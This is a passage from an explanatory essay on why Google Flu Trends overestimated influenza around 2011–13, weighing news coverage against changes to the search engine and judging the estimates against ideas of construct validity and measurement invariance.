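These objections are mostly about whether a Twitter system would keep working, and they don't undermine the finding that talk about flu and reports of infection diverged in 2012–13. The earlier research does give the objections some support, as Broniatowski and colleagues noted that keyword counts had matched the CDC's data during the 2009 pandemic but not in more recent seasons.

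The same filtering is much harder to apply to searches. A sick person and a worried one may both type "flu symptoms," and nothing in the query distinguishes them. Wojcik and colleagues made some progress by having trained coders set aside queries about news or research, such as "Obama sore throat" and "Spanish flu." People who reported symptoms generally did not make more searches of this kind, so removing these searches loses little information about illness. But coders can't identify a healthy person who reads about an epidemic and then looks up its symptoms.

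### How strongly news affects health searches

Researchers had seen the effect of news on searches before GFT existed. *Cancer Internet Search Activity on a Major Search Engine, United States 2001-2003* found that Yahoo searches about cancer rose with news coverage. The biggest spike in US searches for prostate cancer in 2003 seemed to come largely from news in Australia that had spread online.

Ebola is the clearest example because almost nobody in the United States had it. In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015) estimated that Americans made 26.1 million searches for "Ebola," 4.2 million for "Ebola symptoms" and 22,200 for "Do I have Ebola" in the six weeks to October 31, 2014. The country had had four confirmed cases by then. In the illustrative equation, *p* was practically zero, so all of these searches came from *b*. Even searches about symptoms,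 which look like a sign of illness, can come almost entirely from healthy people.

Towers and colleagues measured news coverage of Ebola by counting the videos about it that Fox News and MSNBC posted each day. Their model treats interest as an infection that people catch from the news and recover from after searching. The model accounted for 65% to 76% of the daily variation in searches and tweets. At first, each additional video was associated with about 22,000 searches for "Ebola" and 4,000 for "Ebola symptoms."

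These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the videos, since a newly confirmed case would lead to both more videos and more searches. The model also showed no sign that people who had lost interest regained it within the six weeks. If flu news works the same way, coverage would have to keep reaching new people for a surge to last months.

Researchers who study flu searches have to separate the effect of news from that of illness. In *Incidence of Online Health Information Search*, Liang and Scammon (2013) used weekly data from 32 states between 2004 and 2011. They compared searches for "flu symptoms" with the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness and the number of newspaper and wire stories about flu per million residents. More illness and more news were both associated with more searching. After they accounted for the time of year, the pandemic and internet access, adding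 illness to their model explained about 2% more of the variation in searches, and adding news explained a further 7%.

They also found that searches rose more steeply with illness when there was more news, although accounting for this improved the model's fit by less than 1%. A winter with a lot of flu and a lot of news coverage, like 2012–13, would therefore produce slightly more searches than the two separate effects would suggest.

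*Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* gives another example. In 15 of 17 countries, searches for the medical names for loss of smell and taste rose in the week when the media identified these as symptoms of COVID-19 or in the following week.

### Lazer and colleagues' objections

Coverage therefore probably raised GFT's estimates in January 2013, but Lazer and colleagues called the evidence for Google's explanation "tenuous" and gave three main reasons.

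Google's chart is labeled as covering 2004 to 2013, but it seems to plot news volume only from about the second half of 2010. It therefore leaves out both the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, and shows essentially one winter in which heavy news coverage coincided with a large error. This makes the chart very weak evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

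Lazer and colleagues doubted that flu received more media coverage in 2012–13 than in 2005–06 or 2009, when the 2009 model did relatively well. But Google built that model in September 2009, using data from both earlier periods. Any query that surged during the 2005–06 bird flu scare without a rise in illness would have matched the CDC's figures poorly, so the selection procedure would have tended to leave it out. The model's good fit to 2005–06 and spring 2009 is therefore weak evidence that it could stay accurate during a new scare.

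GFT's performance in autumn 2009 is better evidence, because most of that period came after the training data ended. Its estimates peaked slightly below the official figure although the pandemic was still in the news, so news coverage alone was evidently not enough to make GFT overestimate flu.

The subject of the coverage may matter as much as its volume, though. People worried about bird flu in 2005 could search for "bird flu," and those worried in 2009 could search for "swine flu," a term Google had deliberately left out of the model. The stories in January 2013 were about ordinary flu, so worried readers were more likely to use the same words as people who were ill.

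GFT was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy news coverage. This is the most damaging objection to the idea that searches by worried but well people caused the error, but a small increase in their searching may have been enough. In the illustrative equation, the rate at which well people search, *b*, would have had to be 2.1 times its usual value if ill people normally search for flu 100 times as often as well people, or just 1.2 times if they search 15 times as often. Well people may have searched that much more for reasons other than news. Liang and Scammon found that searches for "flu symptoms" were higher in the two seasons after the 2009 pandemic than before it, even after accounting for illness and news.

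A lasting change in people's habits would differ from the burst of worry that Google described. It also wouldn't explain why GFT's long run of overestimates began in August 2011, because the seasons that Liang and Scammon studied ended before then.

Some of the error in 2012–13 also came before the main coverage. GFT's estimates put the start of that season in late September, about two months before the CDC's data did and well before the CDC's press release in December. When Copeland and colleagues at Google retrained the existing model on data from 2003 to 2012, its estimate for the week of January 13 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. Retraining alone removed about two fifths of the error, which suggests that the relation between searches and visits had already shifted by 2012.

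News coverage could plausibly have caused part of the January 2013 peak, especially the continued rise after the official count of doctor visits for flu had started to fall. But it poorly explains why the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, including summers and a mild winter with little flu to report.

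## Changes to the search engine that produced the data

In *The Parable of Google Flu*, David Lazer and colleagues argued that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause of GFT's long run of overestimates than news coverage. They thought the search page had begun to prompt people to make flu searches they would not otherwise have made, so GFT counted more searches for the same amount of illness.

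"The Parable of Google Flu" uses the term "algorithm dynamics" for the changes engineers make to improve a commercial service and the changes consumers make in how they use it. Engineers alter the data when they add a row of suggested searches to the page, and so do users when millions of them start typing whole questions instead of single words. By this definition, a surge of searches by worried people is also part of algorithm dynamics. The dispute over GFT is about how much of the error came from users and how much from engineers.

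Lazer and colleagues used the term "blue team" dynamics for cases where a provider changes its service to suit its business and the change alters the data. Companies like Twitter and Facebook constantly re-engineer their platforms, so researchers may be unable to repeat a study that is only a year old. Lazer told Live Science that Twitter also makes trending topics more popular by telling users which topics are trending.

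"Red team" dynamics occur when users manipulate the data for their own ends. Political campaigns and companies know that journalists watch Twitter, so they try to make their candidate or product trend. Others have used Twitter and Facebook to spread rumors about stock prices. Lazer and his coauthors saw no sign of manipulation in GFT, but they warned that the temptation to manipulate the data grows as researchers get better at monitoring people through these platforms.

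### How a suggestion can raise the estimate

The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. Someone types a general flu query, such as "flu symptoms."
2. The results page offers links to related searches, such as flu treatments or the difference between flu and a cold.
3. The person clicks a link, and Google runs a second search.
4. If the second query is on GFT's list, GFT counts it and the query fraction rises.
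5. GFT's equation converts the higher fraction into a higher percentage of doctor visits, although nobody else has fallen ill.

In the illustrative equation used earlier, *g* has risen. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Google Flu Trends Can't Track the Flu (Yet)* gives the example of a search that includes "sore throat." The results page lists both "flu" and "cold," and the user then looks up how to tell them apart.

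A click raises the estimate only if it leads to a search that the person would not have made anyway. In *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, Zeiger (2012), then Google's chief health strategist, announced a feature that listed conditions related to the symptom a person had searched for. He wrote that people who searched for a symptom often went on to search for a related condition. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people used to type the name of a condition as their next search, and 40 click on one once the page lists it. Those 40 clicks then add only 10 searches.

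The new feature could even reduce the number of searches. Search Engine Land (2012) described it as compressing a two- or three-step process into one. Someone who used to try several descriptions of a symptom before finding the name of an illness might now find it after the first.

To raise GFT's estimate, search suggestions also have to increase flu searches by a larger percentage than searches in general, because GFT divides flu searches by total searches. If 1,000 out of a million searches are on GFT's list, the query fraction is 0.001. Adding 20% to flu searches alone raises it to about 0.0012, but adding 20% to all searches leaves it at 0.001.

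Suggested searches could have produced errors this large only if people clicked on them often. With a slope of 1 in GFT's equation, the estimate for the first week of 2012 implies about 1.7 times as many flu searches as expected from the official figure, and the estimate for mid-January 2013 implies about 2.5 times as many. If all the extra searches came from people clicking from one search on GFT's list to another, and each click could lead to a further one, about 40% of listed searches would have had to lead to another listed search in January 2012, and about 60% a year later. Those rates are high for links that Google normally put below the search results, according to *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008).

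Fewer clicks would be enough if people came from popular queries that were not on the list. The 2009 model used about 160 queries, many of them rare. If people enter a popular flu query 10,000 times a week and a rare one 100 times, and 1% of the popular searches lead to a click on a link to the rare query, the rare query's count doubles. However, Google usually based its suggestions on what other people had searched for, so its links probably led to popular queries more often than to rare ones.

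### What Google changed, and when

Lazer and colleagues pointed to two changes in particular. In June 2011, Google announced that it would suggest additional searches. They took this to mean that people making general searches about flu would see suggestions to search for treatments. In February 2012, Google announced that it would list possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues thought this might explain an increase in searches about how to tell flu from a cold.

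Google's description of the June 2011 change gives their argument little support. Provine (2011), a product manager at the company, presented the change as a feature for people looking for a list. A search for "greek philosophers," for example, now produced a row of links to individual philosophers. His other examples included Seattle neighborhoods, cruciferous vegetables, Van Gogh's paintings and the casts of films. He did not mention any health searches, though Google might have treated "flu symptoms" or "flu medicines" as requests for a list too.

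Google offered related searches before 2011. In June 2008, Mukherjee and Westall announced that these suggestions would keep up better with current events. Someone who searched for "tomatoes" that month would see suggestions about a salmonella outbreak. In March 2009, Google extended related searches to more queries, including longer ones, and introduced the improved version in 37 languages (Google, 2009). Both changes came before Google revised GFT in September 2009, so the revised model's training data already reflected some of the effect of suggestions. Only later changes could have made its estimates drift upward.

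The February 2012 feature is much closer to the proposed mechanism. Google's software analyzed web pages to find conditions that seemed related to the symptoms in a search, and users could click on a condition to search for it. Fever and cough were obvious candidates for such a list. But Zeiger announced the feature on February 13, six weeks after the week in which GFT was 65% too high, so it could not have contributed to that error, though it could have contributed to the errors of the following winter.

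Two less prominent changes in the same month also fit the mechanism. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) lists 40 changes for February, including one that made the "Searches related to" section appear for significantly more queries and another that updated the model that chose the suggestions. That model partly used which queries people typed one after another. If many users searched for "flu symptoms" and then "flu or cold," Google might start suggesting the second query to everyone who entered the first, so a change in some users' behavior could spread to others through the search engine. Like the symptom feature, though, these changes came too late to explain January 2012.

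*The Parable of Google Flu* also mentions that Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Most of them had little to do with flu searches, and none of the entries in the list published by Google (2012) mentions health. Twenty-three belong to a project called "Answers," which displayed sports scores, weather forecasts, currency conversions and similar information directly on the results page. Only one concerns search refinements, making them more diverse. Four concern autocomplete, which predicts a query as someone types, and two of those were for users in other countries or searching in Japanese.

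Later authors have repeated the number without this detail. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) lists the 86 changes among the developments that GFT's static model could not handle. Its analysis supports the view that the model's declining accuracy played a major role in the errors of 2011–12. This conclusion does not depend on whether changes to the search engine caused the decline, because a model that is never refitted will make errors whenever the relation between searches and illness changes.

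The June 2011 change came before the run of high estimates, which Lazer and colleagues counted from August 21 of that year. This timing is weak evidence that the change caused the high estimates, because Google changed its search engine so often that some change would have come shortly before the errors whenever they started.

### Which searches rose with the errors

The critics also used Google Correlate, a public matching tool, to compare the queries that matched GFT's estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu closely followed GFT's errors. The critics saw this as a sign that Google's suggestions might have changed what people searched for.

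This comparison can help identify which searches rose, but not why. A healthy person who has read about an epidemic may also look up treatments or whether a runny nose is a sign of flu. A general increase in flu searching, whatever its cause, would have raised both GFT's estimates and the counts for such queries.

Treatment searches may also have had too little weight to matter. Cook and colleagues found that searches for cold and flu remedies made up only 4% of the search volume in the 2009 model. These searches alone would have had to increase almost fortyfold to raise the total to 2.5 times its expected level. Searches about how to tell flu from a cold could have had much more influence if Google classed them as searches about flu symptoms, which made up 69% of the volume.

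Lampos and colleagues had access to Google's own query data and could test the queries directly. They rebuilt the GFT model and examined 21 weeks from December 4, 2011 to April 28, 2012, when it greatly overestimated flu. They measured each query's influence by recalculating the estimates without it. These five queries had the most influence:

| Query | Average share of the estimate |
|---|---|
| rsv | 24.5% |
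| flu symptoms | 17.5% |
| benzonatate | 6.2% |
| symptoms of pneumonia | 6.0% |
| upper respiratory infection | 3.9% |

RSV is respiratory syncytial virus, a different winter virus, and benzonatate is a cough medicine. None of the five queries is about telling flu from a cold. Lampos and colleagues concluded that interest in other diseases and general concern had pushed the estimates up.

The symptom feature could have led people who searched for "cough" to search for the name of an illness such as RSV. But ten of the 21 weeks had passed before Google announced the feature, and the published averages do not show whether "rsv" became more influential afterward. A query that made up a large share of the estimate also did not necessarily cause the error, because it could have contributed just as much in winters when the estimates were accurate. The rebuilt model had only 66 queries, so it may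 have differed from the public one in other ways too.

For the same weeks, Lampos and colleagues also tried a model that used 316 queries and weighted each one separately. It was much more accurate, and it gave no weight to any of the five queries in the table. Both models used searches made through the same search page, so if Google's changes had increased flu searches of every kind, both should have produced estimates that were much too high. The problem that winter was therefore probably confined to certain queries, although these could have included some that Google had started to suggest.

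### Comparing the two explanations

The illustrative equation offers a possible way to distinguish worried searchers from a changed search engine. If well people search for flu more often, *b* rises and adds a roughly constant number of percentage points to the estimate. If the search engine leads everyone to search for flu more often, *g* rises and the error grows as more people fall ill. Using the same constants as before, the table compares a tripling of *b* with a 39% rise in *g*, which has the same effect when 4% of people are ill.

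| Share of people ill | Estimate if *b* triples | Estimate if *g* rises by 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 9.9% | 11.5% |

GFT's record does not fit the simplest version of either explanation. Its error was 1.13 percentage points in the first week of 2012 and 6.04 points in mid-January 2013, so healthy people cannot just have been adding a fixed number of searches in both winters. In figures from Copeland and colleagues, GFT was 30% too high in the week of December 23, 2012 and 134% too high three weeks later, whereas a lasting change to the search engine should have made it too high by about the same proportion each time. The Christmas holidays inflated the official figure in the first of those weeks, which exaggerates the difference, but the proportion was still rising in January.

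Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. They compared week-to-week proportional changes in the official figure with those in GFT's estimate. Between 2010 and 2013, the official change was about 0.65 times GFT's.

For example, if the official figure rises from 2% to 3%, it increases by 50%. If GFT is always one point too high, it rises from 3% to 4%, an increase of only 33%, and the factor is 1.5. If GFT is always 50% too high, it rises from 3% to 4.5%, and the factor is 1. A factor of 0.65 means GFT rose by about 77% here, so it exaggerated the change. Random variation in GFT's estimates would also lower the factor. A fixed number of extra searches would raise it, and a lasting change in *g* would leave it at about 1.

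The factor also differed between regions, from 0.35 in New England to 1.0 in the region that covers Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska. A nationwide change to the search page would not explain this difference well. Local news could explain it, since Boston declared a public health emergency in January 2013. Random variation may also have contributed.

News coverage increases when there is more flu, so it can produce an error that grows with illness. Suppose coverage doubles *b* when 2% of people are ill and triples it when 4% are ill. The estimates are then 3.0% and 5.9%, both about 50% too high. A change in the search engine might produce the same pattern. As *Algorithmic futures* points out, GFT's own high estimates added to the coverage at the peak. This makes the effects of news coverage even harder to separate from those of changes to the search engine.

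The table assumes that ill people search for flu 100 times as often as well people, and the test is also weaker if the gap is smaller. At 100 times, the error from a rise in *g* is 4.5 times as large when 8% of people are ill as when 1% are. If ill people search only 15 times as often, the error is 1.9 times as large, because well people then make a much larger share of the searches that the engine multiplies.

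Google's retraining test roughly separates the lasting part of the error from the sudden part. When Copeland and colleagues retrained the model on data from 2003 to 2012, its estimates for the five weeks around the peak fell by 21% to 26%. The remaining error grew from 2% of the official figure in the week of December 23 to 82% in the week of January 13.

A change to the search engine in 2011 or early 2012 could have caused the part of the error that retraining removed, but it is very unlikely to have caused the part that appeared within three weeks during heavy news coverage. Most of the retraining data came from before 2011, though, so the retrained model probably did not correct enough for any recent, lasting change.

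Most plausibly, both sides were partly right. Something had been raising the estimates since 2011, and news coverage then added a large surge in January 2013. The evidence that search suggestions caused the lasting change is circumstantial, because people could have become more used to looking up flu for reasons unrelated to the search page.

The two causes may also have reinforced each other. Since 2008, Google had designed its related searches to follow current events, so a wave of flu news could have changed both the suggestions and the number of worried readers. In that case *g* and *b* rose together, and the error could not be divided exactly between them.

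### Secrecy and the failed replication

Google never published GFT's list of queries, so Lazer and colleagues tried to recover it with Google Correlate. But Correlate could match only national data, and Google had chosen the queries by comparing regions. Correlate included an example of matching actual flu activity, with the note "this is how we built Google Flu Trends!", but clicking on it did not produce GFT's search terms.

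Correlate also did not return any of the sample queries in Google's papers, and they did not seem closely related to either GFT's estimates or the CDC's figures. Lazer and his coauthors suspected that Google had disguised the real terms. Later work by Lampos and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that suspicion, because "symptoms of pneumonia," which Cook and colleagues had discussed in 2011, was among the five most influential queries in the rebuilt model.

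Lazer and colleagues found that Google had published two very different estimates for September 20, 2009. GFT's main page gave 4.25%, close to the CDC's 4.22%, but a file that was supposed to contain the same model's estimates gave 1.46%. An old copy of the website in the Internet Archive showed that the file contained the original 2008 model's results, which Google had mislabeled as those of the 2009 revision. Anyone who used the file to evaluate the revised model would have been evaluating the original.

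They found a similar discrepancy in the 2013 model's estimates and could not explain it. For October 6, 2013, the main page gave 1.41% and the file gave 0.33%, while the CDC's figure was 1.27%. When they tried to ask Google, the feedback form led to a page saying the company could not reply. The paper by Copeland and colleagues listed only "google.org" as a contact.

Lazer told Live Science that Google deserved "an F on replication." He and his coauthors accepted that privacy prevented the company from releasing all its search data, but they thought it could still release weekly totals. They published the data behind *The Parable of Google Flu* so that others could repeat their analysis.

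Google kept the queries secret on the grounds that curious readers would distort the estimates by searching for them. That reason applied much less to a model that Google had retired. After September 2009, publishing the original 45 queries could have distorted the estimates only through the 11 that the revised model had kept. Researchers could then have studied how searches for the other 34 changed as the search page changed.

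### Data that could settle the question

Google had the means to measure the effect of its suggestions directly. Mukherjee and Westall wrote that the company was constantly running experiments to improve search. One such experiment could show related searches to a random group of users and hide them from another group in the same week. Both groups would have the same amount of illness and see the same news, so any difference in how often they made the searches on GFT's list would come from the suggestions.

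If the group with suggestions made 1,200 such searches per million and the other group made 1,000, the suggestions would have raised *g* by 20% compared with a page that had none. To test whether suggestions caused the drift after 2009, Google would need to compare the newer suggestions with those users saw when it built the revised model. If the newer suggestions had increased listed searches by only 5%, they could not explain an estimate that was 65% too high.

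Google's ordinary search logs could also help if they recorded whether someone typed or clicked each query. Weekly counts for each of GFT's queries would then show how much of the increase came from clicks. A new feature should cause a jump in clicks at its launch that lasts after news coverage fades. A surge in worry should appear mostly in typed queries and fade with the coverage. Some worried people would click on suggestions too, so the counts would work best alongside an experiment.

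Comparing countries could also test whether the June 2011 feature caused GFT's lasting overestimates. According to Provine, the feature worked only in English on google.com, but GFT also ran in countries where most people searched in other languages. If the feature was the cause, GFT should not have started overestimating flu in those countries at the same time. Their flu seasons and news coverage differed from those in the United States, so this comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment.

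To measure the effect of worry, researchers would need to know whether the people searching were ill. A survey like the later one by Wojcik and colleagues, repeated every winter from 2009 to 2013, could have shown whether healthy people were searching for flu more often, and whether they typed the queries themselves or followed Google's links.

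## Whether the number measured influenza

The errors described so far are all gaps between GFT's estimates and the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI). Even a perfect match would not have shown that GFT tracked influenza itself. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) was the first to compare GFT with laboratory tests for the virus.

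The study covered 166 weeks from the five flu seasons from 2003–04 to 2007–08. Its standard for influenza activity was the percentage of specimens that tested positive at about 140 laboratories. National estimates from Google Flu Trends (GFT) had a correlation of 0.94 with visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), but only 0.72 with positive tests (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.79). ILI visits had a correlation of 0.85 with positive tests (0.81 to 0.89). GFT shared 88% of its variation with ILI visits and 51% with positive tests.

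The estimates came from the original model, which Google had fitted to about three quarters of the same weeks, so the 0.94 mostly measures fit to known data. The 0.72 doesn't have this problem because Google never fitted the model to laboratory results. However, all three series rise in winter and would correlate somewhat for that reason alone.

### What searches added to visits

GFT can follow the virus rather loosely even if it follows ILI visits closely and those visits follow the virus closely. If the correlation is 0.94 between GFT and ILI visits and 0.85 between ILI visits and the virus, the correlation between GFT and the virus could be anything from 0.62 to 0.98. It would be about 0.80 (0.94 × 0.85) if GFT's departures from ILI visits were unrelated to the virus. A higher figure would suggest that searches contained some information about influenza that visits lacked. The table applies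 this calculation to Ortiz and colleagues' results for each season.

| Season | Visits and positive tests | GFT and positive tests | Expected for GFT if it only followed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2004–05 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 2005–06 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 2006–07 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 2007–08 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| All five | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

GFT did about as well as expected in two seasons and worse in the other three. So when GFT and the CDC's percentage disagreed, the CDC's usually tracked the virus better. With only about 33 weeks in a season, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

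The largest shortfall was in 2003–04, when flu came early, many children died of it, and it got more news coverage than usual. Ortiz and colleagues found nine weeks with an unusually strong influence on the overall result, seven of them in November and December 2003. Without those nine weeks, GFT's correlation with positive tests rises from 0.72 to 0.82. Leaving out the most influential weeks for ILI visits raises their correlation only from 0.85 to 0.86. GFT was thus more sensitive to an unusual season than the official count was, which Ortiz and colleagues established with data from before the 2009 pandemic.

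In 2003–04, GFT estimates also matched test results from two weeks later better than those from the same week, with a correlation of 0.82 rather than 0.67. The same was true of ILI visits that year, but not over the five seasons as a whole. People may have searched and gone to the doctor sooner because they were alarmed, or doctors may have changed which patients they tested, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

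In some local exceptions, GFT correlated more closely with positive influenza tests than ILI visits did. In Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, the correlations were 0.69 for GFT and 0.64 for ILI visits. In the Pacific states in 2007–08, they were 0.88 and 0.77. Both differences are within the margin of error, but they show that a proxy fitted to a measure can, at least in principle, track what that measure is meant to capture better than the measure itself does.

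### What drops out between the virus and the search

In studies that tested patients with ILI during the flu season, between 20% and 70% had influenza, according to Ortiz and colleagues. The studies they cite traced the rest to other viruses, including respiratory syncytial virus, parainfluenza and a common coronavirus. These viruses have their own seasons, so the share of ILI that is influenza changes from month to month and from winter to winter.

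Suppose ILI accounts for 4% of doctor visits in each of two weeks. If 20% of those patients have influenza in the first week and 70% have it in the second, influenza patients make up 0.8% of all visits in the first week and 2.8% in the second. An estimate that matched the CDC's figure perfectly would be 4% in both weeks, even though there was three and a half times as much influenza in the second.

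The ILI count also misses some influenza. Older people and people with certain chronic illnesses may not develop the typical symptoms, so a doctor can correctly leave a patient with influenza out of the count. The table lists what drops out and what enters at each step.

| Step | Influenza that drops out | What enters from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| From infection to fever and cough | Infections with mild or unusual symptoms | Other viruses, which account for 30% to 80% of patients tested in season |
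| From symptoms to a doctor's visit | About half of ill adults, who don't seek care | People who would normally have stayed at home but are worried |
| From symptoms to a counted search | Ill people who don't search, or who use words not on Google's list | Relatives, worried or curious people, and clicks on suggested searches |

Laboratory tests avoid the first problem but have others. The specimens are a convenience sample, made up of whatever doctors happened to send in, and the result is again a ratio, the percentage that test positive. If doctors suddenly test many more people who are worried but not infected, as in late April 2009, that percentage can fall even while influenza is spreading. Ortiz and colleagues therefore had a better standard than ILI visits, but still not a direct count of influenza.

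### Criterion validity and construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. They could compare a new test of anxiety with psychiatrists' ratings, but nobody thought anxiety was simply what psychiatrists rated. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how to validate tests in such cases, and its terms are still standard.

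Criterion validity is how well a test predicts or matches some other measure that people care about. Psychologists call it concurrent validity when both measurements are taken at about the same time, usually because someone wants to replace one with the other. An employer who uses a block puzzle to select workers needs only this kind, because all that matters to the employer is that people who do well on the puzzle also do well at work. GFT did very well by this standard in its first test, where its average correlation with ILI visits in 2007–08 was 0.97. When Ortiz and colleagues repeated the test with positive laboratory results in place of visits, the average correlation was 0.87.

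Researchers need to establish construct validity when no available criterion fully defines what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Someone can use that correlation to predict sweating without interpreting it. But someone who uses it as evidence that the test measures anxiety has to rule out other interpretations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. Similarly, Google could rely on a correlation alone when it wrote that GFT estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but it had to rule out other interpretations when it told the public that GFT estimated how many people had such an illness.

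According to Cronbach and Meehl, the evidence for such a claim comes from a "nomological network," a set of laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. For influenza, the network includes the following expectations:

- When influenza spreads, ILI visits, positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths should all rise, in a plausible order.
- A measure of influenza should rise in an outbreak at any time of year.
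- If the amount of illness stays the same, the measure should not change when newspapers write more about flu or when Google redesigns a page.

GFT met the first expectation in ordinary winters, but it failed the second in spring 2009 and very probably failed part of the third in January 2013. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to repeated success with similar ones. GFT's predictions for nine regions in one winter were similar to each other, because all were compared with the same kind of doctor visits.

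Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that a single coefficient could express construct validity, though they thought researchers could sometimes set limits on it. If a test of creativity has a correlation of 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant task, they tentatively infer that creativity accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in scores. By the same reasoning, influenza would account for at least 51% of the variation in GFT. But this lower limit fails if the two measures share something irrelevant, as they pointed out, and GFT and the laboratory results both follow the seasons.

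#### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction can mean that the test doesn't measure what it is meant to measure, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the study was a poor test of it. All three were possible on January 11, 2013, when the CDC's new figure was only half of GFT's. GFT might have been wrong. Many sick people might still have been at home, contrary to the assumption that they soon show up in the visit figures. Or the comparison might have been unfair because some providers had not yet reported.

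Late reports explained very little. If many sick people had been staying at home, their illnesses should have shown up in tweets about infections, but in New York those tweets matched emergency visits better than searches did. GFT was therefore the most likely source of the error. Comparing the two series could not have settled this without such outside evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl add that anyone who changes a test after a failure must validate the new version on fresh data. Google's revised 2009 model closely matched the first wave of the pandemic, but that match did not validate the model, because Google had used data from that wave to build it.

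#### Could GFT have overtaken its criterion?

A measure can begin as a stand-in for a poor criterion and eventually replace it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first trusted a column of mercury because it rose when things felt hotter. Observers then found that they agreed more closely about the mercury than about their sensations, and that the readings had simpler relations to other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas. Physicists later explained why mercury expands when heated. People now trust the thermometer over their own sense of heat when the two differ.

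If GFT had been a better measure of flu than ILI visits, as the thermometer was a better measure of temperature than touch, a disagreement between them could have counted against the CDC. GFT would have had to match laboratory tests, admissions and deaths more closely than visits did. Results in a few regions suggested that it might, but the national results suggested the opposite. GFT also had no theory behind it, as the thermometer had the theory of heat. Nobody knew why people with flu chose particular search words, so nobody could say under what conditions they would choose different ones.

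### Two later accounts of validity

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined the different kinds of validity into a single concept in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test. It therefore has to be checked again for new groups and settings, and it can change over time. He had written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it.

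Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a measure leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as GFT left out people with flu who didn't search. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something else affects the score, as worry about flu affected GFT's estimates.

Whether something is irrelevant to a measure depends on how the scores are interpreted. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that also requires good reading. The reading requirement distorts the scores if they are meant to measure knowledge, but it is a legitimate part of the test if they are meant only to predict performance in a job that requires both. A close parallel in GFT is "rsv," the most influential query when Lampos and colleagues rebuilt the model. Many people with RSV have a fever and a cough, and they count as ILI cases unless a doctor has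 identified the virus. Searches for RSV are therefore relevant to estimating ILI visits but not to measuring influenza.

Messick also thought that the way a test combines its parts should reflect what researchers know about the construct. GFT's weighting of queries by popularity had no such basis.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. They argued that researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, instead of how the attribute correlates with others. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* describes the disagreement as partly about words. "Validity" can mean that a test really measures something, which is a factual claim, or that an interpretation of a score is justified, which is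 an evaluation.

Influenza exists, and it leads some people to search online. The table applies each account to four uses of search data. The verdicts are inferred from the general definitions, since none of these psychologists was writing about GFT.

| Use | Criterion validity | Messick | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for high school basketball as a sign of flu | Valid while they match | Not justified, because the time of year explains the match | Invalid, because flu doesn't cause the searches |
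| GFT in 2007–08 as an estimate of ILI visits | Valid | Justified for that season | Mostly a prediction, not a measurement |
| GFT in 2007–08 as a sign of influenza | Fairly good, with laboratory tests as the criterion | Partly justified | Valid, because influenza caused some of the searches |
| GFT in January 2013 as a sign of influenza | Poor in level, whatever the correlation | Not justified | Still valid, but contaminated by other causes |

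On a causal account, GFT could measure ILI visits (the second row) only if visits caused the searches, even though Google designed it to estimate visits. Some visits do cause searches, as when a patient looks up a prescribed drug, but usually illness causes both the search and the visit. GFT is therefore a predictor of visits and a rough measure of illness.

The causal account gives the clearest reason to reject basketball searches, and a reason to study what ill people type and why. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that an instrument can respond to influenza and still be so affected by other things that nobody should act on its readings. Borsboom and colleagues treat causation as what makes something a measurement, so the size of the error is a separate question. Messick's account covers that question, but applying it requires judgment about how much evidence is enough.

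### Reliability and measurement invariance

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives consistent results. GFT's national estimates were probably very reliable in this sense. Suppose that one in 1,000 searches is about flu, and that an engineer randomly divides 100 million searches into two halves. Each half would contain about 50,000 flu searches, and the two counts would typically differ by only about 300, or 0.6%. The estimate for January 13, 2013 was 134% too high. Random variation of this kind explains almost none of that error, so counting more searches would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

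Kandula and Shaman found that GFT's errors tended to be larger in states with fewer than six million people than in more populous ones. They suggest that Google's data may have recorded rarer queries as zero in the less populous states. The official percentages are probably noisier in those states too, since fewer providers report.

Validity across time requires something more than reliability, called measurement invariance. The same amount of the construct has to give the same expected reading at every time and in every group:

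E(R | C = c, T = t, K = k) = E(R | C = c)

Here *R* is the reading, *C* is the amount of the construct (influenza), *T* is the time and *K* is the group, such as a region. E means the expected value, or long-run average. The equation means that for a given amount of influenza, GFT's expected reading is the same in every year and region. Individual readings can still vary at random.

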